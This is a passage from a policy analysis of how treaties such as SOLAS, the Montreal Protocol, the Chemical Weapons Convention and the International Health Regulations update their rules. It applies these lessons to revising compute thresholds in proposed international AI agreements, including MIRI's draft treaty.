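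Many differences arise because a state lacks the money or staff to comply in time. A paper submitted to ICAO's 41st Assembly asked the Council to investigate why countries struggle to meet the deadlines for certain standards. Shortening the formal procedure for changing rules doesn't help a regulator that hasn't yet carried out the previous change.

ICAO can change the detailed instructions that supplement its annexes much faster than the annexes themselves. In February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes, because they can cause fires that aircraft systems can't put out. The ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later. The annex on dangerous goods already required states to follow the Council's technical instructions, so the Council only had to change the instructions.

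### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol goes further than the shipping and aviation treaties. It limits how much of each listed ozone-depleting chemical a country may produce and consume, and its parties can vote to tighten these limits or bring a phase-out forward. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Any party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat sends to the others at least six months before their annual meeting. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones, so neither group can impose limits on the other.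 The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties. Parties can't opt out, so a state that won't comply has to leave the protocol or break it.

In March 2007 several governments proposed a faster phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that many manufacturers had adopted in place of the more harmful CFCs. The parties agreed in September to bring the phase-out forward by about ten years, and the adjustment entered into force on 14 May 2008, 14 months after the proposal. The parties again agreed by consensus, so nobody has tested whether a large country would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

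The parties can use this procedure only for chemicals that the protocol already covers. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the protocol, and states have to ratify the amendment. In 1999 the parties were so worried by the record size of the ozone hole that they required only twenty ratifications for an amendment and aimed to bring it into force in January 2001. Even so, it entered into force only in February 2002. Adding HFCs, which warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer, took much longer. Governments first proposed adding them in 2009 and agreed to do so in 2016. The amendment entered into force in 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it.

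Members of a compute treaty designed this way could lower its training limit within about a year, but they would need a new round of ratifications to extend it to the computation used to run AI models.

### Ninety days to object: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the easier procedure for changes to its annexes that are purely administrative or technical. Any party can propose one. The Director-General of the treaty's organisation evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it, and the Executive Council of 41 member states makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change, all the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An undisputed change can therefore be in force about a year after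 it is proposed.

An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, which can still approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. An approved change binds every party. This procedure keeps the speed of tacit acceptance for easy cases and provides a vote for hard ones. Drafters reused it in the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not yet entered into force. The United Nations handbook cites that treaty's amendment article as a model of clear drafting. A state can still argue that a proposal doesn't qualify for the procedure because it isn't technical, but under the test-ban treaty the conference settles that question too.

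Amending the convention's main text is far harder. A majority of all the parties must vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment.

The parties first used the easier procedure to change the lists of chemicals after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two groups of these agents to the list with the strictest controls. The Council recommended this on 14 January 2019. Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected in April, so the matter went to the conference. On 27 November 2019 the parties agreed by consensus to add agents from both proposals, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost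 20 months after the first proposal.

Novichoks had been public knowledge since the 1990s, but until 2020 states didn't have to declare them or admit inspectors under the rules for listed chemicals. This lag of more than twenty years did less harm than it might have because the treaty's main text already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was listed. An AI treaty could also combine a broad ban with a list or threshold that determines what inspectors check routinely, although "too dangerous to train" is harder to define than "used as a weapon".

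### Adding chemicals to the Stockholm Convention

The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel long distances. It initially covered twelve of these chemicals, and its drafters expected to add more.

Any party can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts first checks whether the chemical meets the treaty's scientific criteria. If it does, the committee writes a profile of the risks and then a study of possible controls, including their costs and the available substitutes. Each stage usually takes a year because the committee meets annually. The conference of the parties makes the final decision, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting. The listing takes effect one year after the UN notifies the parties.

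During that year, a state can opt out by declaring that it can't accept the listing. States can also declare, when they join the treaty, that no new listing will bind them until they ratify it. Doing nothing then keeps them out, the reverse of tacit acceptance. Australia, one of these states, had accepted none of the first 20 additions when researchers counted them for a survey discussed below.

The European Union proposed listing one of these chemicals, PFOA, in June 2015. Manufacturers had used it to make non-stick coatings and fire-fighting foam. The committee spent more than three years on the proposal, and the conference listed PFOA in May 2019 with exemptions for certain uses. The UN sent out the formal notice that December, and the listing took effect on 3 December 2020, five and a half years after the proposal.

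The related Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, makes a different trade-off. A new entry on its main list binds every party from the date the conference chooses, with no opt-out. But the conference can add an entry only by consensus, so any one party can block it.

### How long the five procedures take

The table adds the time spent on technical preparation to the time taken by the formal stage. The last column shows the factor by which a fixed compute threshold would drift over that total time if training efficiency tripled each year.

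| Procedure | Example | Preparation and adoption | Adoption to effect | Total | Drift of a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | Lost containers, 2021–2026 | About 3 years | 19 months | About 4½ years | 140 |
| Chicago Convention annexes | Typical amendment | About 2 years | 8 months | About 2 years 8 months | 19 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | HCFCs, 2007–2008 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months | 3.6 |
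| Chemical Weapons Convention | Novichoks, 2018–2020 | 13 months | 6 months | 20 months | 6 |
| Stockholm Convention | PFOA, 2015–2020 | About 4 years | 19 months | 5½ years | 420 |

In every case except the Montreal Protocol, the parties spent longer preparing and agreeing on the change than waiting for it to take effect. The Montreal figure starts with the formal proposals in March 2007, so it leaves out much of the technical work, which the standing expert panels had already done. The Novichok figure also leaves out whatever the governments did before October 2018. These are single examples rather than averages, and their starting points differ.

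With those caveats, the treaties don't look much slower than domestic agencies. The 16 American rules that GAO studied took about four years on average, longer than three of the five examples here. One reason is that states have agreed to easy procedures mainly in fields where they want similar things. The times therefore show how fast the procedures can work when governments cooperate, but are a poor guide to how long a contested change would take.

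### A survey of 691 environmental treaties

The five procedures are well known partly because they work, so they may give too favourable a picture. A broader survey in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* examines 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, each with at least three member states. Only 335, or 48.5 per cent, have any amendment procedure of their own. Some have several, for example one for the main text and another for an annex, which makes 491 procedures in all.

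The researchers divided each procedure into three parts: how the parties adopt an amendment, what has to happen before it enters into force, and whom it then binds. They found 52 combinations and grouped them into four types.

Under a **Hard Veto**, a rule changes only if every party consents, and the change then applies to all of them. For example, amending an Arctic agreement on oil spills requires the written consent of all its parties, and an amendment takes effect 120 days after the last party completes its domestic procedures.

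A **Soft Veto** also lets any party block adoption, but an adopted amendment can enter into force for some parties while others stay out. Under the treaty on plant genetic resources for food, for example, members adopt amendments by consensus. An amendment enters into force once two-thirds of the members ratify it, and it binds only those that do. A government can therefore avoid an argument by joining the consensus and then never ratifying.

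With a **Soft Majority**, no single state can block an amendment, but each can refuse to be bound by it. Under the climate convention, if the parties can't reach consensus, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt an amendment. It enters into force once three-quarters of all the parties have accepted it, and binds only those that have.

With a **Hard Majority**, once enough states agree to an amendment, it binds every party that stays in the treaty. Under the tropical timber agreement, for example, a member that fails to accept an amendment in time loses its membership.

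| Type | Who can stop the change for everyone | How a state avoids being bound | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Any party | By blocking the change | About a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Any party, at adoption | By blocking it or not accepting it | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | A large enough minority | By objecting or not accepting | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
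| Hard Majority | A large enough minority | By leaving the treaty | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |
| No procedure of its own | Vienna Convention default | By not accepting | – | 0.10 | 6 |

By these definitions, SOLAS and the Stockholm Convention have Soft Majority procedures for their annexes, while Montreal adjustments are Hard Majority. Hard Majority procedures are rare, and only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state that neither consented nor left. Most of these cover minor matters or protect the states with most at stake. For example, a majority can amend the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but each of its three original parties, all nuclear powers, has a veto. In the few cases where a majority could impose an important change on everyone, the parties had never amended the treaty.

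States are more willing to give up control over annexes. The survey found 163 procedures specifically for annexes, and 53 per cent of them were of the Soft Majority type. It matters less if states follow different versions of a list or quota than if they disagree about how the treaty's institutions work. But if a third of the members reject an amendment, the old rules can still apply between most pairs of states. A treaty with six members, for example, contains 15 pairs. If one member rejects an amendment, the old rules continue to apply in five of them, and if two reject it, in nine.

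Treaties between very unequal powers are less likely to have an amendment procedure. The median inequality score, which compares the parties' economic output, was 0.30 for treaties without a procedure and 0.23 for those with one. When unequal states do write a procedure, they tend to choose a Hard Veto. A Hard Veto is also more likely when the United States or Russia is a party. The researchers' explanation is that a powerful state does better in open bargaining than under a voting rule, so it prefers treaties that nobody can change without its consent. China is more often a party to treaties with Soft Majority procedures, partly because it has signed fewer small agreements and more global ones.

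The researchers found no trend towards easier amendment procedures. Newer environmental treaties are more likely than older ones to have an amendment clause, but the mix of clause types has hardly changed since 1945.

### Why the averages don't settle the matter

In the survey, treaties with Soft Majority procedures had 2.75 amendments on average, about three times as many as those with Hard Vetoes. But negotiators choose the procedure, so the survey can't show that adopting a Soft Majority procedure would lead to as many amendments in an AI treaty. Negotiators who expect to revise a list of chemicals every few years are likely to write an easy procedure and then use it often. The need for updates would then explain both the procedure and the number of amendments.

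Soft Majority treaties also tend to be much larger. Many have a permanent secretariat, regular meetings and scientific advisers, any of which might lead to more amendments. The comparison with treaties that have no procedure is even less reliable, because a small group of states can replace an old agreement instead of amending it, and the replacement wouldn't count as an amendment. Treaty age is less of a problem, since the median year of signature was 1993 or 1994 for all four types.

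The averages don't rise consistently from the strictest type to the most permissive, as we would expect if ease of amendment were the main cause. Treaties with a Soft Veto had fewer amendments on average than those with a Hard Veto, which is harder to satisfy. The Hard Majority average is based on only 30 procedures, so a few treaties could change it a lot. Amendment counts also don't measure whether the amendments came in time or dealt with anything important.

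The survey supports a more modest conclusion, that an easy procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for updating a treaty. Parties sometimes amend even treaties with Hard Vetoes, and the parties to some Hard Majority treaties have never used their power.

### Why some agreements change again and again

*Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) took a different approach to a similar set of treaties. It recorded each protocol or amendment that parties added to 371 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2015. Parties had added at least one to 38 per cent of the agreements. The researchers then used event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go between illnesses. It estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which parties change their agreements at a given time, while allowing for the other factors in the model.

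One theory is that states revise an agreement when they learn something they didn't know during the negotiations, for example that governments sign it but don't ratify it. China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries too little financial and technical help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund for this purpose, and both countries later joined. New members can also lead to revisions. Ten countries concluded the whaling convention in 1946, mainly to manage whale stocks for hunting. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they voted to set the limits for commercial whaling to zero.

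The statistics fit this account. At the extremes, the main models imply that an agreement that none of its signatories had ratified would change 26 to 42 times as fast as one that all of them had ratified. If a tenth of the signatories hadn't ratified, the same estimates imply a rate of change about 40 per cent higher than with full ratification. New accessions and wider disagreement among the parties at the time of signing were also associated with faster change.

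Treaties with an amendment clause changed at roughly twice the rate of those without one. When Laurens and colleagues separated amendments from protocols, they found that the clause raised the rate of amendment about fivefold but had no clear effect on protocols. This is better evidence than the survey's averages because the model controls for the treaty's subject, the number of signatories and how demanding the obligations are. But the researchers acknowledge that negotiators may have written these clauses into the treaties they most expected to change.

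The effect of regular meetings of the parties was not statistically significant in the full sample. It became significant when the researchers removed the extreme cases, and again when they separated protocols from amendments. They suspect that MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, distorted the full-sample result. MARPOL had changed more often than any other agreement in the sample, but it was recorded in the data as having no intergovernmental committee. In practice, IMO's environment committee meets regularly and does that work, so MARPOL's frequent changes are hardly evidence that meetings have no effect.

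Agreements with scientific and stakeholder committees didn't change more often, and in one version of the analysis they had fewer amendments. Laurens and colleagues suggest that the committees may be badly designed, or that governments' interests outweigh the advice. This is a warning for proposals that rely on an expert panel to keep AI rules current. But the study grouped very different bodies together, so it doesn't show that expertise is useless. The Stockholm Convention's committee prepares each listing for a decision, while other committees only offer general advice.

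The study also counts only formal changes. The parties to an American convention on sea turtles have not amended it since signing it in 1996, but they have adopted many resolutions at their meetings. Resolutions are quicker than amendments because nobody has to ratify them. They may also carry less legal weight under domestic law, as the American court's ruling on methyl bromide showed.

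## Do fast procedures survive a powerful state's objection?

When governments broadly agree, tacit acceptance can bring a new rule into force within about a year and a half of its adoption. In 2025 the United States opposed two changes that other governments wanted to make this way, one to curb emissions from ships and one to update the rules for international health emergencies. It helped stop the shipping rule before governments could adopt it. The health rules took effect on schedule, but not for the United States.

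### A charge on ships' emissions

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to bring international shipping's emissions to net zero by around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their plan for enforcing that target. It would add a chapter to Annex VI of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. According to IMO (2025), the annex has 108 parties, which account for 97 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage.

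Large ships would have to use fuels with steadily lower emissions or pay, according to Gabbatiss (2025) in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. Ships would have a lower target of cutting emissions per unit of energy by 4 per cent in 2028 and 30 per cent in 2035, and an upper target of 17 per cent and 43 per cent. A ship that missed the lower target would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above it, while one that missed only the upper target would pay $100 a tonne. Researchers at University College London expected the charges to raise $11–12 billion a year for a new fund.

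The IMO's environment committee took up the plan in April 2025. The US delegation walked out midweek, calling a carbon price "blatantly unfair". The committee usually works by consensus, but Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the last day. The committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with China, India, Brazil and the EU in favour and Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates against. Another 25 states abstained, including Pacific islands that wanted a charge on every tonne. The supporters had 80 per cent of the votes cast, well above the two-thirds they would need for formal adoption in October. The IMO expected the rules to enter into force in 2027, 16 months after adoption.

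The United States spent the summer campaigning against adoption. On 12 August four members of President Trump's cabinet issued a joint statement (US Department of Energy, 2025). They called the framework "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Trump Administration Slams UN Climate Framework as a Carbon Tax*, 2025). They also argued that it would benefit China by requiring expensive fuels that nobody could yet supply worldwide. In October the administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against governments that supported the framework.

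King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Venezuela and several other governments also objected, predicting higher commodity prices. Some states also objected to how much the framework delegated to the IMO's Secretariat, which could have settled important details without the parties' approval.

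### The argument over silence

The committee met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. On 15 October, the United States asked it to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance.

ENGINE, a news service on ship fuel, compares tacit and explicit acceptance. Tacit acceptance works much as it does for ship-safety rules, except that the parties have ten months to object. To stop the framework this way, opponents would have needed objections from 36 of the 108 parties, or from parties that together have half of the world's tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, supporters would have needed ratification by 72 states that together have at least half of the tonnage to bring it into force.

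According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, the US argued that such a divisive measure should go through the slower procedure, explicit acceptance. It accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Most of the states that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, replying that the IMO had relied on it for more than 50 years and that nobody had questioned its use for the framework until that day. The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that ratification could mean years or decades of uncertainty. China seemed to favour explicit acceptance a day after supporting the framework.

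The American argument had some merit. States had adopted tacit acceptance for technical changes that few governments opposed, not for a charge worth more than $11 billion a year. But the IMO had announced in April that it would use the procedure, and the United States made this argument two days before the planned vote on adoption. The timing suggests that the United States wanted to block the framework more than to improve the procedure.

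The committee never settled the argument. On the Friday, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent. That count covers 135 states, but the annex has only 108 parties, so states that could not have voted on the amendment itself could apparently vote on the adjournment.

Tacit acceptance would probably not have saved the framework even if the committee had adopted it, because formal objections from 36 parties among the 57 states would have been enough to block it. The procedure keeps a change from failing when governments don't get round to ratifying it, but gives little protection against a large group determined to stop it.

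The United States isn't one of the largest shipping nations, so it could not have assembled such a group through its weight in shipping. Its influence came from the size of its market and its readiness to use tariffs. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, another law firm's note, describes the outcome as the IMO bowing to American opposition. But the framework had other determined opponents too, and we can't tell from the votes how many governments changed sides under pressure, because the April vote was on the draft and the October vote was on whether to postpone the decision.

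### A second year of delay

The committee returned to the subject in the spring of 2026. The United States now wanted the IMO to drop the framework and repeated that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*. Observers quoted in Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* thought slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted the framework, which would fall short of the two-thirds needed for adoption.

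*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework came through the September talks largely intact. Another round in November ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations had begun to argue that compulsory payments fell outside Annex VI. If they are right, the easy procedure for changing the annex can't introduce the payments, however many states want them.

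The committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and, instead of voting on adoption, approved an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline starts with one target instead of two and doesn't specify the cuts. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Tonga's delegates warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes. Talks resume in April 2027, and under the outline the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than the IMO first planned.

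Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, did not want to force a vote. He thought a decision that divided the members would make later work harder, including guidelines, checks and fuel certification. An international body depends on its members to enforce its rules, so its leaders may avoid a vote even when they think they can win it.

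### The health rules that took effect without the United States

The International Health Regulations set out how states must detect, report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. The World Health Assembly, where every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a vote, can amend them. An amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it by a deadline. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, contrasts this with the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in 2025 but which needs ratification before it can enter into force.

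The United States itself started the revision, as Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. It proposed a broad set of changes in January 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the regulations. That May, the Assembly first sped up future amendments, cutting the time between formal notice and entry into force from 24 months to 12 and the time for rejection from 18 months to 10.

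Governments then submitted more than 300 proposals, and on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus. The amendments created a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name a national authority for the regulations. They also set up an implementation committee and a mechanism to coordinate funding. Joe Biden's government supported the amendments (*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2024).

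WHO gave formal notice of the amendments on 19 September 2024, so states had until 19 July 2025 to object. By then Trump had returned to office and begun to take the United States out of WHO. Even if it left, the amendments would have bound it unless it objected, because a state can be a party to the regulations without belonging to WHO. WHO received the American rejection on 17 July, two days before the deadline.

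Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave their reasons in a joint statement that HHS, the US health department, published the next day. They objected that the amendments expanded WHO's authority without adequate public input, used vague terms and would compel countries to adopt digital health documents. They also thought the amendments did too little about WHO's susceptibility to political influence, especially from China, and could threaten free speech and the US's right to make its own health policy. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) also warned that WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. That is wrong, because the regulations only let WHO recommend such measures.

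The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after the Assembly adopted them. Eleven states had rejected them, but only Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have done so for political reasons. The other seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, had run out of time to get their parliaments' approval. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had earlier rejected the shorter timetable, so the new text was not due to bind them until September 2026. China and the United Kingdom accepted the amendments.

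A shorter objection period of four months would have closed on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump took office, and the United States would probably have been bound by the amendments because the Biden government supported them. But more states would have failed to get parliamentary approval in time, and a president who opposed the amendments could still have withdrawn from the regulations.

The United States remains a party to the earlier version, so it still has to report serious outbreaks. The refusal creates some confusion, for instance about how the United States would respond if WHO declared a pandemic emergency, a level of alert it hasn't accepted. But the old and new versions are similar enough for the system to keep working.

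### Counting what a refusal leaves out

When a state opts out, the old rule usually still governs its dealings with every other party. A treaty with *n* parties has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of states. If *r* states refuse a change, the new rule applies only among the other *n* − *r*, which form (*n* − *r*)(*n* − *r* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Parties | Refusals | Pairs in total | Pairs under the old rule | Share |
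|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 30 | 1 | 435 | 29 | 7% |
| 30 | 2 | 435 | 57 | 13% |
| 196 (health regulations, 2025) | 11 | 19,110 | 2,090 | 11% |

A few refusals therefore quickly break up a small treaty but not a large one. By this count, the American rejection of the health amendments on its own affected only about 1 per cent of the pairs.

The count is useful for rules about how states deal with each other, such as which health certificates they accept from travellers. It is misleading for a limit on AI training, which is meant to protect every party from what companies do inside one country. For such a limit, the important figure is how much training takes place under the old rule.

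Suppose a treaty with 30 parties cuts its limit from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a state with no frontier developers refuses the cut, its refusal has little effect unless companies move their training there. If the United States refuses, the old rule again covers only 29 of the 435 pairs of parties, but many of the companies that could train models above the new limit may continue to do so. The same would be true of China, and a refusal by both would leave most frontier developers under the old limit.

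An opt-out for either China or the United States could work almost like a veto, because the two governments would probably not decide independently. If China expected the United States to refuse the cut, accepting it would hold back Chinese companies without protecting China from American models. The United States would have the same problem if it expected China to refuse. A refusal by one would therefore make a refusal by the other much more likely, and smaller states would have less reason to accept a limit that no longer covered the leading developers.

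Repeated refusals would widen the gap. If training efficiency triples each year and the treaty lowers its limit to match, then after three years a state that has refused every revision will allow training runs 27 times the size of the treaty's limit. The health regulations have less of this problem, because an old duty to report an outbreak is still useful years later. A refusal would also matter much less if the treaty were raising its limit, since the refusing state would only be holding its own companies to a stricter rule.

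Drafters could copy the IMO's tonnage condition and block a change if the objectors held at least half of the world's AI computing power. This would avoid a rule that bound everyone except the leading developers. But a single state with that much computing power could then block any change, leaving the old limit in place, much as the shipping talks have stalled without a new rule.

### Why states may still need opt-outs

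A fast procedure may still need an opt-out. The survey of environmental treaties found that states rarely agree to be bound by future changes they can't refuse, so the United States and China might never join an AI treaty that lacked an opt-out.

The health regulations give some support to this view. The right to reject gave Germany, Canada and the others time to consult their parliaments while the amendments took effect elsewhere. Without it, they would have had to break their own constitutional rules or hold up everyone else. The Assembly might also have found consensus harder to reach in 2024 if governments had known they couldn't refuse the result later.

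Opt-outs may also explain why the United States responded so differently to the two changes. It could opt out of the health amendments by sending a letter, so it had no need to stop other countries from adopting them. Opting out of the shipping charge would have done little, because foreign-registered ships carry nearly all American seaborne trade and would have passed on the cost. The United States therefore had a reason to block the framework for everyone. These are only two cases, though, and different administrations handled them. One let the health amendments through in 2024, and another fought the shipping charge in 2025.

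A state that opts out of a lower training limit remains bound by the old limit and by the treaty's inspections. That is better than the state leaving the treaty, at least until better training methods make the old limit irrelevant. But when a powerful state opts out, the old limit still applies where most of the training happens.

### Which updates cause disputes

Many updates pass under the same procedures without trouble. In the spring of 2026, while the Net-Zero Framework was stuck, the same committee adopted a new area in the north-east Atlantic where ships must burn cleaner fuel. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) gives 1 September 2027 as the expected date of entry into force. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, the change would have taken effect about half a year sooner if the October adjournment had not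 stopped the package containing it and other routine amendments. The health regulations also had an easy update before the pandemic. In 2014 the Assembly made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life, and the change took effect for every party in July 2016.

The contested updates made bigger changes than the routine ones. The Atlantic area applied a kind of rule that the parties had long accepted to one more stretch of sea, at the request of the countries on its coast. The Net-Zero Framework introduced a new kind of payment, would have moved billions of dollars between countries and industries, and gave international officials a say in how the system worked. The disputed health amendments likewise created a new level of alert and new institutions, and raised the question of who should pay for poorer countries' preparations. Technicality doesn't explain the difference, since a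 rule on the carbon intensity of fuel is at least as technical as a rule on its sulphur content. The routine updates weren't always free either, since low-sulphur fuel costs shipowners money.

An update is therefore more likely to cause a dispute if it changes the original bargain, especially if it places a heavy burden on a state that can resist. A new method for counting FLOP, or a correction for a more efficient type of chip, could pass easily. A cut in the compute threshold would change only one number in an annex, but if it forced a company in California or Beijing to cancel a training run, that company's government would have good reason to treat it the way the United States treated the shipping charge.

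## How would proposed AI agencies update their rules?

A lower compute threshold would burden the United States and China more than anyone else, so the designers of an AI agency have to decide whether either country can block such a change. Two versions of the same draft treaty, published about two months apart in 2025, take opposite approaches.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the later version, from November 2025. Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people until researchers know how to make it safe. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require advance permission and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Further training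 of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body would run it day to day under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years and could recall. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, send the council recommendations and sometimes sit in on its discussions, but they would have no vote.

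The technical body can change the thresholds, and it can test models trained within the limits to find out whether the limits need revising. The procedure that lets a developer train a large model therefore also provides the evidence for the next revision, which is rare among US agencies. The technical body makes ordinary changes "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which seems to mean that a new threshold stands unless a member vetoes it. Because the veto has no deadline, a developer planning a training run could not be sure that a new threshold was final.

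MIRI's drafters kept the council small so that few governments have to agree. Every new member would get a veto too, which would make changes harder to pass.

The same two governments can also amend the main text. They must send the proposed amendment and their reasons to all the parties, but it takes effect without ratification as soon as the council agrees. MIRI's draft would therefore bind every party outside the council to amendments it had not consented to, unless it left the agreement. Few environmental treaties can do this. Those countries would still have reasons to join, because the agreement denies AI chips to non-members and allows sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

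The United States and China give up much less sovereignty over updates, since no lasting change can happen without their consent. The draft requires a great deal of them in other ways, such as allowing foreign inspectors into their data centres.

### The thirty-day emergency power

If delay would be a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of the restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The EU's markets authority has a similar power over short selling, but it can renew its own measures, whereas the director-general needs both the United States and China to agree to keep a change in force.

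A compute threshold hardly drifts in thirty days, so the power is fast enough, provided that the council confirms the change.

Suppose a laboratory outside the coalition publishes a method that cuts the computation needed for training to a tenth. The director-general immediately lowers the ban threshold from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the monitoring threshold from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. China wants to keep the new thresholds, but the United States refuses, perhaps because many American universities and small companies train models just above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The old thresholds therefore return after thirty days.

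The refusal changes little for the larger runs. Any run above the monitoring threshold needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the Chinese inspectors could keep refusing runs between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP one at a time. These runs may also use only techniques on an approved list, which wouldn't include the new method. A disagreement between the two governments therefore stops a particular run, even though it leaves an existing threshold in place. The United States could retaliate by refusing harmless Chinese runs.

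The smaller runs are a bigger problem because, once the old figures return, a developer can train a model with just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling anyone. With the new method, that model would match one that used to need almost 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, can perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At half that speed they would finish the run in about 15 days, so the first such model could be ready about six weeks after the director-general acted.

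China would have few ways to respond. It could argue that these runs break the agreement's general ban on work towards superintelligence. But that ban covers activities "as described in this Agreement", and the council would need American consent to find a violation. If China withdrew, it would have to give up its own large clusters.

The draft has no rule on whether the director-general may reissue the same change for another thirty days. If the director-general could do so indefinitely, one official could override a member's veto, which neither government is likely to accept. If the change cannot be reissued, the emergency power provides a month for negotiation. It is also unclear whether a government could veto the change during the thirty days. The emergency clause implies that it could not, but a government could claim that the draft's general veto applies to this decision of the technical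 body, like any other, from the first day.

The methyl bromide case suggests that even a confirmed change might not bind American companies unless Congress had clearly told them to follow the technical body's latest figure.

### Majority votes in the earlier version

The earlier version appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article III of that version sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to states elected for two years. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto.

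The director-general has the same thirty-day emergency power, but the council can confirm a change by majority. Members first try to reach consensus, then vote if they haven't reached it after 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could make the new threshold last.

The difference in voting rules matters most when governments are unsure. If each member independently had a 70 per cent chance of supporting a change, a council of two acting by consensus would confirm it 49 per cent of the time, while a council of 15 voting by majority would confirm it 95 per cent of the time. Even if governments didn't decide independently, the larger council would still confirm many changes that the two-member council would not.

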